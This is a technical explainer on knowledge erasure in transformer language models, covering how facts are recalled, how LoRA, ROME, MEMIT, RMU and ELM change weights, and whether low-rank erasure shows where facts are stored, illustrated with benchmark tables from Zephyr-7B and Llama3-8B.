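# Low-rank and full-rank knowledge erasure in transformers, and what they show about where facts are stored

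## How a transformer recalls facts and how its weights can be changed

Knowledge erasure, or unlearning, means changing a trained language model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, knowledge of a chosen subject. The subject may be one person's private data, a series of novels, or the biology of dangerous pathogens. What a model learned is stored somewhere in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a list of facts that an engineer could edit. Removing knowledge from the model itself therefore requires either retraining it without the unwanted text, which is prohibitively expensive for large models, or changing its weights after training.

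Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, trained small add-on matrices in the early layers of several models, which reduced their accuracy on questions about bioweapons to near the level of guessing. They reported that this spared unrelated knowledge better than general fine-tuning did. The result concerns erasure, but readers may take it as evidence of where the models stored the knowledge. Judging that inference requires knowing how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, recalls a fact, and what it means to change its weights slightly.

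### One fact on its way through the network

Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a competent model continues with "Paris". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: the Eiffel Tower, location, Paris. The network computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector at every position:

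new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. At the token "Tower", it can bring in information from "Eiffel", which the model needs to identify the tower. The MLP processes each position separately. Most accounts of stored facts begin with the MLPs, partly because they hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

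An MLP consists of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading it as a lookup. Call the rows of the first matrix k₁, k₂ and so on (the keys) and the rows of the second v₁, v₂ and so on (the values). Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + …

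Each product x·kᵢ measures how well the incoming vector x matches the pattern kᵢ. The function f cuts off poor matches, and the remaining matches determine how much of each value goes into the output. On this reading, the vector at "Tower" matches some keys tied to Paris landmarks, and the layer adds values that make "Paris" a more likely word.

To see whether real keys behave like this, Geva, Schuster and their co-authors sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as passages ending in the same word, while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows. The link from keys to values was looser. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word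 matched the next word of its key's top passage in at most about 3.5 percent of cases, though this is far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, a later paper by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), traced how facts are recalled in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models, by blocking parts of the computation and measuring the effects. First, the early MLPs add many related attributes to the vector at the last token of the subject. For "Iron Man", this vector encoded words including "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Switching off the early MLP outputs at that position in GPT-2 reduced the share of subject-related words by about 88 percent, while switching off attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent. Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is in") moves to the final position of the prompt.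 Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. In 68 percent of GPT-2's correct answers, at least one attention update to the final position already had the answer as its top word, compared with 31 percent for MLP updates.

For the Eiffel Tower, early MLPs would add information about Paris, France and iron at the position of "Tower", and attention at the word "in" would pick out Paris.

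### Why the lookup reading is still a hypothesis

The formula above is exact, but the claim that its terms are stored facts is an interpretation. The 2020 paper offers it as a conjecture, Meng and colleagues call their version a hypothesis, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of the layer.

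The versions also disagree on what a key is. Meng and colleagues treat the whole second MLP matrix as an associative memory, in which the activation vector that enters the matrix is the key and the vector that comes out is the value. A key in this sense belongs to an input, such as a mention of the Eiffel Tower, and normally involves many neurons. This definition is more useful for changing a matrix because it specifies what the matrix must return for each input.

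This picture may be too simple. In the 2020 experiment, a typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68 percent of examples the layer's top word was not the top word of any single active value. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) shows one feature for Michael Jordan connecting directly to facts about him, but presents this as a simplification. Models represent far more features than they have neurons, so they spread each feature over many neurons, and the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

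Facts may also be stored outside the MLPs. The 2023 study found that an attention head's own parameters encoded the link from subject to attribute for 30 percent of the answers that attention extracted in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction in which attention selects the right fact without an MLP. This shows that such a network is possible, but not that trained models work this way.

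Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) most directly challenge the view that facts are stored in early MLPs. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, they compared model families using causal tracing, which restores single activations in a disrupted run. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar early-MLP pattern, but early attention mattered more in Qwen-based models. A second test, which cut off the same attention layers, barely changed the result. They attributed this to a weakness of the test, then used a blunter intervention that supported their view. The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is also a distilled Qwen, so it is not an independent case. Still, the claim that facts are in the early MLPs seems to hold for some models rather than for transformers in general.

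### Weight changes, rank and LoRA adapters

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Any change to it amounts to adding a second matrix of the same shape, ΔW, so that the new output is Wx + ΔWx. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it. A change of rank one has the form baᵀ, where a and b are vectors, and its effect on an input is

ΔWx = b (a·x)

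A rank-one change to a weight matrix responds to a single input direction, a, and writes in a single output direction, b. A change of rank r is a sum of r rank-one changes, so it responds to at most r input directions and writes to at most r output directions. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, r can be at most 4,096. Full-rank training updates the matrix directly and puts no further limit on r.

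LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, sets the limit in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze W and train two thin matrices whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA

For the matrix above at rank 4, B has 4,096 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 32,768 trainable numbers, one for every 512 of the 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. After training, an engineer can add BA to W, which leaves the model as fast as before, and can later subtract it to recover the original W.

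Hu and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that the weight changes needed to adapt a model have a low "intrinsic rank". In their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough, although the full rank was 12,288. But in those tests they trained the model on new tasks and placed adapters only on attention matrices, so removing knowledge from an MLP may need more directions.

### Editing a fact, erasing a concept, deleting examples

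Knowledge editing gives a model a new answer about one fact. Meng and colleagues did this with a rank-one change to a single MLP matrix, which could, for instance, switch the model's answer for the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. The change makes the matrix return a new value for the subject's key while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Plain fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, so producing the new answer is the easy part. A good edit must also carry over to paraphrases and leave other facts unchanged.

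Deleting training examples is an older problem that grew out of privacy law. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) trace it to methods that tried to make a model indistinguishable from one retrained without those examples. Retraining provides a definite standard for judging deletion, although it is expensive for large models.

Concept erasure has no such standard. What a model has learned about bioweapons comes from countless documents, many of them harmless on their own, and it overlaps with general virology, which erasure should leave intact. Gandikota and colleagues rightly criticize earlier methods for specifying a technical operation, such as reversing the gradient or scrambling the activations, without defining how the model should behave afterwards.

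### The common training objectives

Most erasure methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains the material to remove, and the retain set contains material on which the model's behaviour must stay the same.

Gradient ascent is the simplest way to use the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and gradient ascent raises it. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* why this often goes badly. The loss grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. The downward push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it gets stronger as forgetting proceeds. Meanwhile, the scores of all other tokens rise, including those that make no sense in context, and the model's writing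 gets worse.

Unlearning methods usually add a retain loss to limit damage to the model's other abilities. The simplest version, called gradient difference, trains the model to lower its loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. Gandikota and colleagues instead penalize the new model when its next-token probabilities on retained text differ from the original model's. In both versions, the retain loss acts directly only on the texts in the retain set. Cha and colleagues found that gradient difference still degraded models as updates accumulated. Lizzo and Heck describe another remedy, negative preference optimization, which treats the forget set as dispreferred answers and slows the collapse.

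Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activations, and its output probabilities change as a result. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which one version of the paper calls CUT. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text pushes its activations towards a scaled-up random vector. A second loss term keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the model processes hazardous text.

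These methods date from 2023 and 2024 and are now outdated, but they are still used as baselines. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, compares its own method with RMU.

### How researchers score an erasure

The standard test of forgetting is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues published alongside their method. Random guessing gets 25 percent right, so a successful erasure should lower a model's score to about that level. The questions avoid the most dangerous information and cover its precursors, neighbours and components. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous. A low score is weaker evidence for an erased model, because a model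 that has only become unable to answer also scores about 25 percent.

The usual test of general knowledge is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It also has four options per question and covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020. In erasure work, the score itself matters less than how far it drops after erasure. MT-Bench tests conversation. The model answers multi-turn prompts, and a second model grades the replies from 1 to 10. In *SafeTuneBed* (2025), the grades are for helpfulness, relevance and coherence.

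Gandikota and colleagues ran RMU on several models as a comparison for their own method. Two of them show how to read the scores:

| Model | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 7.2 |
| Llama3-8B, original | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama3-8B after RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 3.9 |

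On Zephyr-7B the result looks nearly ideal. On Llama3-8B the same method removed less of the target knowledge and lowered the general-knowledge score by 22 points. Some of that gap may reflect settings that suited one model better than the other, since RMU was the rival method in this comparison. The three benchmarks also don't measure how natural the model's writing is, and this got worse on Zephyr. When the erased model was prompted about the forbidden subject, the perplexity of its text, as scored by another language model, rose from 6.0 to 24.8 (lower is better).

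Gandikota and colleagues put their adapters on early layers because earlier research had located factual knowledge in early and middle layers, and they report that the adapters worked best there. The success of the erasure may not confirm that the knowledge is stored in those layers, however. A rank-4 adapter trains one number for every 512 in the matrix it modifies. If so small a change removes a concept, is the concept stored in a correspondingly small part of the weights?

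## What the rank of a weight change limits and what it does not

A rank-4 adapter trains few numbers, but it usually alters every weight in the matrix. The entry in row i and column j of a rank-one change baᵀ is bᵢaⱼ, which is zero only if one factor is zero. In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter therefore normally shifts all 16.8 million weights. Low rank restricts the pattern of those shifts. In a rank-one change, every row is a multiple of the same vector, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this regularity can help identify which layer of a model someone has edited.

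### Which inputs an adapter reaches

Write a₁ to aᵣ for the rows of A and b₁ to bᵣ for the columns of B. An input x first meets A, which takes the product of x with each row. B then uses the r results as weights on its columns:

BAx = b₁(a₁·x) + b₂(a₂·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x)

If x is at right angles to every row of A, all the products are zero and the matrix returns the same output as before training. At rank 4, with 4,096 input dimensions, these inputs form a space of 4,092 dimensions. For any other x, the output can change only by a linear combination of b₁ to bᵣ, which is a vector in the column space of B.

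Real activations have no particular reason to lie in that space, since an input does so only if its overlap with all four rows is exactly zero. A rank-one change baᵀ alters the output for every key in proportion to the key's overlap with a. If the keys for two physicists point in similar directions, an edit aimed at one will also affect the other. Meng and colleagues, for example, changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. When they made the edit with MEND, a rival method that computes the weight change with a second network, the model also placed the physicist Robert Millikan in medicine.

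The rank of a weight change limits how many independent directions it can shift outputs in. Shifting the outputs for 100 facts in 100 independent directions requires a rank of at least 100. If all 100 outputs can shift in the same direction, rank one is enough, provided that no key is a linear combination of the others. Such a change can be enough for erasure, because a model that responds to 100 questions with the same useless vector no longer shows any of the 100 answers. RMU, which uses a single random target vector, comes close to this case. A low-rank change can therefore disable a large body of knowledge even if that knowledge is not itself low-rank.

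Other tasks are harder to learn with a low-rank weight change. Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and suggested that adapting a model to a new language might require retraining the whole model.

### Rank and size are separate quantities

How much does a weight change disturb an input that has nothing to do with the edit? Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the rows of ΔW, so that the squared length of the disturbance is

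‖ΔWx‖² = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² + …

Suppose x is a random vector of length one in n dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to one and all have the same average, so each averages 1/n, while the products of different coordinates average zero. The average of (w₁·x)² is then ‖w₁‖²/n, and adding up the rows gives

average of ‖ΔWx‖² = ‖ΔW‖²/n

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The rank of ΔW does not appear in the result.

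Suppose an erasure must shift the outputs for 100 mutually perpendicular keys of length one, each by a vector of length one. A rank-one change can shift them all in the same direction, while a rank-100 change can shift each in its own perpendicular direction. Both changes have a squared norm of 100. In 4,096 dimensions, both shift the output for a random input of length one by an average squared distance of 100/4,096, or about 0.024.

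Rank affects how unevenly a weight change disturbs different inputs. A rank-one change with norm 1 disturbs a unit input pointing along a by a length of 1 and has no effect on inputs at right angles to a. A full-rank change with the same norm can disturb all unit inputs equally. For instance, if it rotates every input and shrinks it 64-fold, each unit input receives a squared disturbance of exactly 1/4,096. A change of rank r and squared norm S must give at least one unit input a squared disturbance of at least S/r. Concentrating the disturbance is useful if it lands on the forget set, but harmful if a neighbouring concept lies in the same direction.

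Real activations aren't random vectors, since they crowd into some directions and rarely enter others. Their uncentred covariance matrix C, the average of xxᵀ over many inputs, records this. The same calculation then gives

average of ‖ΔWx‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For random unit inputs C is the identity matrix divided by n, which returns the simpler formula. If a low-rank change does less damage than a full-rank one at the matrix's output, the reason must be that the change is smaller or that its input directions carry less of the activity that should survive. What happens further on is less certain, because later layers may amplify a small disturbance or ignore a large one.

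A lower rank does not guarantee a smaller change. In GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a Frobenius norm of 6.91 for the learned change at rank 4 and 3.57 at rank 64, against 61.95 for the original matrix. By the first formula, the rank-4 change would disturb random inputs about 3.7 times as much. These figures come from only one attention matrix in one layer, and LoRA's scaling may explain part of the gap, because the method multiplies BA by α/r, where α is a constant that the engineer chooses. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes a scaling design that makes the update's size depend mainly on α and hardly on r.

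In the same measurements, the original matrix had a norm of only 0.32 within the directions that the rank-4 change used, so the change was more than 20 times as strong there as the original weights. Training had placed the change in directions that the original matrix barely emphasized, although it emphasized them more than random directions, where its norm was 0.02.

### ROME chooses the direction by formula

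Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), computes its change to the second MLP matrix directly:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The terms are as follows:

- k∗ is the key for the subject, such as the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues record the activation entering the matrix at the subject's last token and average it over 50 short random prefixes, because the activation depends on the preceding text.
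- v∗ is the output that makes the model give the new answer. They find it by gradient descent on the vector alone, with the weights frozen, and add a penalty if the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" changes.
- v∗ − Wk∗ is the intended change, the gap between the output they want and the one the matrix gives now.
- C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which they estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the edit away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily.
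- The denominator is a single number that scales the edit so that W′k∗ comes out as exactly v∗.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes ROME's formula as preserving old outputs while memorizing a new one. If the columns of a matrix K₀ are the keys to preserve, the formula minimizes ‖W′K₀ − WK₀‖². Since W′ − W = ΔW, this equals tr(ΔW K₀K₀ᵀ ΔWᵀ), which is the average disturbance from the previous section multiplied by the number of keys. ROME therefore minimizes the disturbance to ordinary keys among all changes that produce the new output.

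To find the minimum, we introduce a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for the condition W′k∗ = v∗ and set the derivative to zero. This gives ΔW C = Λk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ on the right gives ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Substituting that into the condition fixes Λ. The problem allows a change of any rank, but the best change has rank one because there is only one new output to produce.

Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J illustrate both ways of reducing damage. They gave the model 2,000 false facts, one at a time, and compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer and with fine-tuning under a cap on how much any single weight could change. The paraphrase score is the share of reworded prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The neighbour score is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the original answer is still more probable.

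| GPT-J | Paraphrase score (%) | Neighbour score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with capped weight changes | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Capping the size of the weight change in fine-tuning, without limiting its rank, prevented almost all the damage to neighbours, but the edit no longer worked on about half of the paraphrases. ROME protected the neighbours equally well and still worked on the paraphrases. The comparison isn't a controlled test of rank, because ROME also differs from fine-tuning in how it chooses the output vector. It does show that limiting the size of a change can protect neighbours without limiting its rank.

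### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the target key is (1, 0) and the model should keep its outputs for two other keys: (0.8, 0.6), which is close to the target, and (0, 1), which is unrelated to it. All three keys have length one.

A plain rank-one edit uses the target key itself as the input direction. The neighbour overlaps with the target key by 0.8, so the neighbour's output moves by 0.8 of the intended change. The unrelated key's output does not move. The total squared disturbance is 0.8² + 0² = 0.64.

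The covariance-weighted edit starts from the two keys to be preserved. Adding up their outer products gives

C = [0.64 0.48; 0.48 1.36]

with the semicolon separating the rows. C⁻¹k∗ is then proportional to (1.36, −0.48). Dividing by 1.36, so that the target still receives the full change, gives the input direction (1, −0.35). The neighbour now moves by 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.35, or about 0.59, and the unrelated key moves by −0.35, which means in the opposite direction to the edit.

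| | Plain edit | Covariance-weighted edit |
|---|---|---|
| Input direction | (1, 0) | (1, −0.35) |
| Movement of target (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Movement of neighbour (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Movement of unrelated key (0, 1) | 0 | −0.35 |
| Total squared disturbance | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Squared norm of input direction | 1 | 1.12 |

The weighted edit is about 12 percent larger in squared norm and still does less damage, so the whole gain comes from its direction. But it spreads the damage, shifting the output for an unrelated key by a third of the intended change, where the plain edit left that output alone. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the keys stand for. The plain edit would be better if the unrelated key mattered most.

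A higher rank would not help here. In two dimensions, a full-rank edit could also move the output for (0, 1) at right angles to the intended change. That movement would reach the neighbour as well and increase both disturbances.

The edit can leave the neighbour completely undisturbed, but this requires the input direction (1, −1.33), which moves the unrelated key by −1.33 and raises the total squared disturbance to 1.78. With thousands of dimensions, there are often more directions that the protected keys do not use, and null-space projection confines the edit to those directions.

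Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same quantity for the general case. The fraction of the intended change that reaches another key kⱼ is

p(k∗, kⱼ) = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀkⱼ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

which gives 0.59 and −0.35 in the example. It is zero only if the two keys are at right angles after a rescaling that makes the covariance equal in all directions. How often the keys in real models come close to that is an empirical matter.

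### Editing many facts raises the rank

Applying ROME repeatedly can change many facts. Each edit adds at most one to the rank of the total change and disturbs all the earlier edits, so the first edit is disturbed the most times. Hu, Cao and colleagues derive the disturbance of an old fact after n edits as the sum of the n intended changes, each multiplied by its overlap p. They report that the models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits.

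MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed as the successor to ROME, solves for all the new facts together:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ has one column for each new key, and R has one column for each intended change. C₀ is the average covariance of the old keys multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ preserves the old outputs better but makes the new ones less accurate. ROME requires the new output to be exact, whereas MEMIT minimizes the squared errors on old and new facts together. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J), with each layer supplying part of the change that remains.

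Since R has one column per fact, the rank of ΔW in each layer is at most the number of facts, and it can't exceed the matrix's smaller dimension. In GPT-2 XL the edited matrix is 1,600 by 6,400, so a batch of more than 1,600 facts can produce a full-rank change.

Full-rank changes need not be destructive. Meng, Sen Sharma and their co-authors used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J, more than enough for the change to its matrices to reach full rank. The edited model gave the right answer on 96.7 percent of the edited facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 percent, compared with 27.0 percent before the edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, accuracy was 21.0 percent on the edited facts and 0.9 percent on unrelated ones. The total change could reach full rank in both cases, so rank can't explain the difference. MEMIT solves for all the edits jointly and uses several layers,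 which probably explains much of it, and a flaw in ROME's original code may have contributed.

For single facts, ROME and MEMIT hardly differ. When Gupta and colleagues restricted both to one layer of GPT-2 XL and used a repaired version of ROME, the neighbour scores were 75.3 and 75.2 percent. They also built a batch version of ROME, called EMMET, which still requires exact outputs and handled up to 10,000 edits with results similar to MEMIT's. Its formula inverts a matrix of overlaps between the new keys, which was often numerically unstable until they added a small constant to the diagonal. The algebra suggests that this instability arises when two keys are nearly identical but need different outputs, because the change must then be very strong in the direction that separates them.

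### One rank-one edit can disable a model

The flaw in ROME's code is the clearest evidence that low rank does not make a change small. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared single rank-one edits that wreck a model with 1,000 ordinary rank-one edits. In GPT-2 XL, the worst harmful edit raised the model's perplexity on a test text from 68.77 to 26,084.66, while the worst ordinary edit raised it to 74.32.

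They traced the difference to the denominator in ROME's formula, which averaged 0.04 for harmful edits and 9.60 for ordinary ones. The numerators differed by only a factor of about two, so dividing by a number close to zero made the harmful updates enormous. The denominator is the overlap between two versions of the subject's key. In the published code, one version was averaged over random prefixes and the other had no prefix. The two are usually similar. But when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, it has no earlier text to attend to, so its unprefixed key points in a very different direction and the overlap nearly vanishes.

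Using the averaged key throughout lowered the worst perplexity to 70.71, but the edits then succeeded on only 5.19 percent of these unusual subjects in GPT-2 XL. The test prompts had no prefix, so they produced a key that the edit no longer matched. Adding a random prefix to the test prompts raised success to 100 percent. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) identified the same inconsistency in the code and found that using either version of the key consistently prevented the disabling edits.

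*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces the collapse by editing a model to place China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word of the prompt. The edit raised the model's perplexity 50-fold, and the norm of the update was off by three orders of magnitude. Changing the capital of Germany to Paris caused no collapse, because "Germany" came in the middle of its prompt.

### Trained adapters have no formula to set their size

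Training determines the directions and size of a LoRA adapter's weight change, so the learning rate, number of steps, α and retain loss all matter. Rank can affect the outcome indirectly by limiting which weight changes training can reach. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) finds such an effect in ordinary fine-tuning. After further training on 20 billion tokens of code, fully fine-tuned models scored 0.545 on tests of their earlier abilities, while models with rank-256 adapters scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.613 for full fine-tuning and 0.616 for rank 256. The mathematics texts were mostly English sentences and caused the least forgetting overall, so there was less forgetting for a low rank to prevent.

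These scores alone do not show whether the adapters forgot less because their changes were smaller or because the changes avoided sensitive directions. The adapters also learned less of the new material. An erasure experiment has the same problem if the low-rank run removes less of the target knowledge than the full-rank run, since a weaker erasure usually does less damage.

When a low-rank adapter does cause forgetting, a few directions can account for most of it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) examined the singular vectors of weight matrices, which are the directions in which a matrix acts, ranked by strength. Matrices trained with LoRA had new vectors near the top of the ranking, called "intruder dimensions", that did not appear after full fine-tuning. The forgetting was concentrated in these vectors, and changing their strength after training showed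 that they caused it. Models trained on several tasks in sequence with LoRA accumulated more intruder dimensions and tended to perform worse.

LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning, according to work that *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reviews, so a comparison that uses the same learning rate for both may mostly reflect which method that rate suits better.

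## Low-rank against full-rank erasure in one controlled comparison

A clean test of whether low rank protects other knowledge would compare two erasures that differ only in rank. Gandikota and colleagues nearly did this. They erased biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B with the same training objective, once through rank-4 adapters and once by training the layers directly with no limit on rank. The model's MMLU score fell by about 2 points with the adapters and by 13 with the unrestricted training.

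Gandikota and colleagues presented the method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), at NeurIPS in 2025. They think an erased model should show no trace of the knowledge, write normally when the subject comes up, and keep its other abilities.

### A target built from "expert" and "novice" prompts

A language model gives the same text different probabilities depending on what comes before it. After the prompt "You are an expert in bioweapons", technical details become more likely than they are after a prompt about a novice. ELM turns this difference into a target for the erased model:

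P_erased(X) ∝ P(X) × (P(X | novice) / P(X | expert))^η

P(X) is the original model's probability for a text X, and P(X | expert) is its probability for the same text after the expert prompt. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure. The alternative prompt doesn't have to describe a novice, and Gandikota and colleagues also suggest "expert in biology".

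By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the formula is proportional to P(novice | X) / P(expert | X), the odds that a novice rather than an expert wrote the text. ELM gets these odds from the original model's probabilities, so it needs no separate classifier to recognize expert text.

ELM applies the formula to each next token. Suppose that the original model has only three candidates for the next word:

| Next word | Original | After novice prompt | After expert prompt | Target at η = 1 | Target at η = 5 | Target at η = 500 |
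|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical term | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Everyday word | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Vague filler | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 1 |

At η = 1, the technical term loses half its probability and the target still resembles ordinary writing. At η = 5, the term's probability is almost zero. Gandikota and colleagues use η = 500. If one word's novice-to-expert ratio is 1 percent higher than another's, this setting multiplies its probability relative to the other word's by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Taken literally, the formula then puts nearly all the probability on the token with the highest ratio, however unlikely that token was at first. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, that token may make no sense in the sentence.

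ELM therefore pushes the model far from its original behaviour on the forget set, but unlike gradient ascent, it has a stopping point. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target.

### The three losses

All three parts of the training objective use cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q over tokens drawn from a distribution p. It is lowest when the model's distribution q equals p. The total loss is

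L = λ₁ L_erase + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_fluency

where the λs are weights that the engineer chooses.

- L_erase compares the new model's predictions on the forget set with the target P_erased.
- L_retain compares its predictions on the retain set with those of the original model.
- L_fluency compares its predictions with the target on harmless replies to prompts from the forget set.

The retain set can be general text, such as Wikipedia articles, or text about neighbouring concepts. The first version of the paper, *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge* (2024), gives the example of the harmless biology texts that came with the WMDP benchmark.

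The original model writes the replies used to train the new model with the fluency loss. It receives a prompt from the forget set, followed by a stock sentence that describes the subject as harmful and suggests a more pleasant one. It then continues the text, guided by the target formula. The new model trains on the result, but the loss covers only the continuation, so the model learns to answer a hazardous prompt with harmless text without learning to write the prompt itself.

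This training produces odd answers. Gandikota and colleagues asked the erased Zephyr how a genetic difference between two virus families affects vaccine development. It replied that the subject sounded "too dangerous to pursue" and suggested changing the subject. They say a model should ideally behave as if it had never encountered the erased concept in training, but such a model would have no basis for calling a vaccine question dangerous. They present the change of subject as a design choice that other prompts can alter, but the erased model still recognizes the subject, at least well enough to avoid it.

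### Choosing the layers, rank and strength

Gandikota and colleagues varied three settings before fixing them for their later experiments. Adapters on early layers erased the target knowledge more effectively than adapters on later layers, and layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr gave the best balance between forgetting and general ability. Lowering η weakened the erasure but affected general benchmark scores less. The adapters' rank made no clear difference.

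The final configuration used rank 4, η = 500 and layers 4 to 7, and changed both attention and MLP matrices. The forget set contained 5,000 passages on biosecurity and 1,000 on cybersecurity, none longer than 700 characters. The model's scores on the target subjects dropped suddenly about halfway through training and then fell slowly, with biosecurity taking longer than cybersecurity.

### The comparison on Zephyr-7B

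For the full-rank run, they removed the adapters and trained the layers directly:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biosecurity (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 |
| ELM, full rank | 25.4 | 27.1 | 45.2 | 3.4 |
| ELM, rank-4 adapters | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 |

Full fine-tuning cut the conversation score by more than half, while the adapters barely changed it. The adapters are therefore the better choice for using ELM on this model at these settings. It is less clear whether their low rank explains the result.

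The original model scored 39.4 points above guessing on biosecurity. Full fine-tuning removed 39.0 of those points and the adapters removed 34.7, so some of the extra damage from full fine-tuning may be a result of its more thorough erasure.

The drop in MMLU probably doesn't explain most of the gap in forgetting. When Gandikota and colleagues left out the fluency loss in another adapter run, the biosecurity score fell to 27.6 and MMLU fell only to 55.7. This closed about half of the gap while lowering MMLU by less than one point. Closing the last two points might lower MMLU more, however, and none of the adapter runs that kept the retain loss went as low as 25.4. The nearly equal cybersecurity scores are weaker evidence, because that score is easy to lower. Training towards random targets instead of P_erased brought it down to 28.7 but left biosecurity at 57.9.

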